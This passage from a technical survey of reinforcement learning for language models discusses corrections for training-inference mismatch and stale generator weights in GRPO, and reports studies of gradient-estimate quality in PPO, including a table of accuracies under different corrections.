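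The zero-mismatch experiments suggest that combining corrections can work well. Together, limiting the token ratios and discarding responses with a large total mismatch kept GRPO close to the matched run. Without that run for comparison, though, it would have been hard to choose the thresholds.

### Responses from old weights

Generating long responses takes time, so many systems keep updating the model on stale data, produced by a generator that still uses older weights. Song and colleagues varied the learning rate η and the number of updates S between generator refreshes, using GRPO on Llama models with one and three billion parameters.

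In the main experiment, all runs with Sη up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ were stable, and all runs with Sη of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. The age of the data, counted in updates, therefore doesn't predict stability on its own. Four times as many updates between refreshes can be safe if each update is a quarter of the size. Song and colleagues also prove that the bias from stale data is at most of order Sη. Like the frozen-copy argument for trajectories, the proof bounds how far the parameters can move while the data age.

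The collapsing runs failed after about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵/η updates, which is 32 updates at η = 10⁻⁶ and 320 at η = 10⁻⁷, so a lower learning rate may only postpone a collapse. The agreement in timing is less precise than it looks, because the method detects a collapse only when the generator is refreshed. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the collapse could have happened at any time in the first 32 updates.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compares corrections for rounding errors and stale weights. One of them, score centering, subtracts the average of ∇log π, which is zero under the policy's own probabilities but not under another policy's. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens equal probability, but the generator picks the first 60% of the time. Without this correction, the average update favours the first token by 0.1 in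 its log-odds, even if both tokens have an advantage of 1.

Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. They ran the generator at 8-bit precision to create rounding errors. In the stale runs without resynchronisation, the generator kept its initial weights throughout. The table gives test accuracy, which was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with matching, up-to-date weights.

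| Correction | 8-bit generator | Stale generator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, ratios limited to 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Li and colleagues' method | not tested | 31.7% | 30.3% |

The corrections recover nearly all of the loss from rounding errors but much less of the loss from stale weights. Li and colleagues explain that rounding errors stay about the same size, whereas each biased update moves the trainer further from the stale generator and so increases the next bias. Their method therefore refreshes the generator when the importance weights become too uneven. It did not improve accuracy over using both corrections, but the test had only 64 problems, which is too few to measure small differences reliably.

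Less extreme staleness can do much less harm. *GAC* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on data that were 16 updates old and removed the part of each update that lay along a persistent direction caused by staleness. The model averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% when trained on fresh data. Other methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

Stale data may also look worse than they are. *DORA* (2026) found a success rate of 58.9% for fresh responses and 55.6% for responses one update old, but the gap disappeared when it compared problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to overlap with an update. The comparison does not measure how stale responses bias the gradient.

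Discarding the oldest data can introduce another bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that doing so may remove a disproportionate share of the harder problems. The prompts in the training data would then no longer follow the distribution the designer chose.

### Learning when the conditions fail

Learning can still succeed when these assumptions fail, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the critic in the two-state example tolerates moderate departures from μ. Worst-case theorems can also greatly overestimate how much data a typical problem needs.

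Measurements of gradient quality in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) support this view. The paper studied PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated robots. It compared ordinary gradient estimates, from about 2,000 state-action pairs, with a reference estimate from ten million, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was often low and sometimes zero or negative, and it generally decreased during training, even though the agents kept improving.

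Stochastic gradient methods can work with low similarity because they average out noise over many updates. If noise is the only source of error and 2,000 samples give a cosine similarity of 0.1, reaching 0.9 in a single update takes about 840,000 samples. But the average of 100 updates of 2,000 samples each has a similarity of 0.71, provided that the policy changes little in the meantime. The reference gradient used the same kind of advantage estimate as the training updates, so the comparison mostly measured noise and left out bias from the critic and from the missing discount factor.

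Ilyas and colleagues tested the critic separately on a simulated walking robot. The critic's predictions closely matched its training targets but differed from the true values by about 50%. Even an inaccurate critic can reduce noise, and agents trained without any critic earned only slightly more than a tenth as much reward.

Other results point to an error that more data would not fix. PPO improves a surrogate objective, which approximates the return using data from the previous policy. Ilyas and colleagues consistently found PPO steps later in training that lowered the true reward, even when they estimated the steps from several orders of magnitude more data than usual.

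More accurate gradients do not always lead to better learning. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compared PPO's gradient estimates with a reference computed from ten million samples. On a simulated reaching task, the set-ups that performed better had less accurate gradient estimates.
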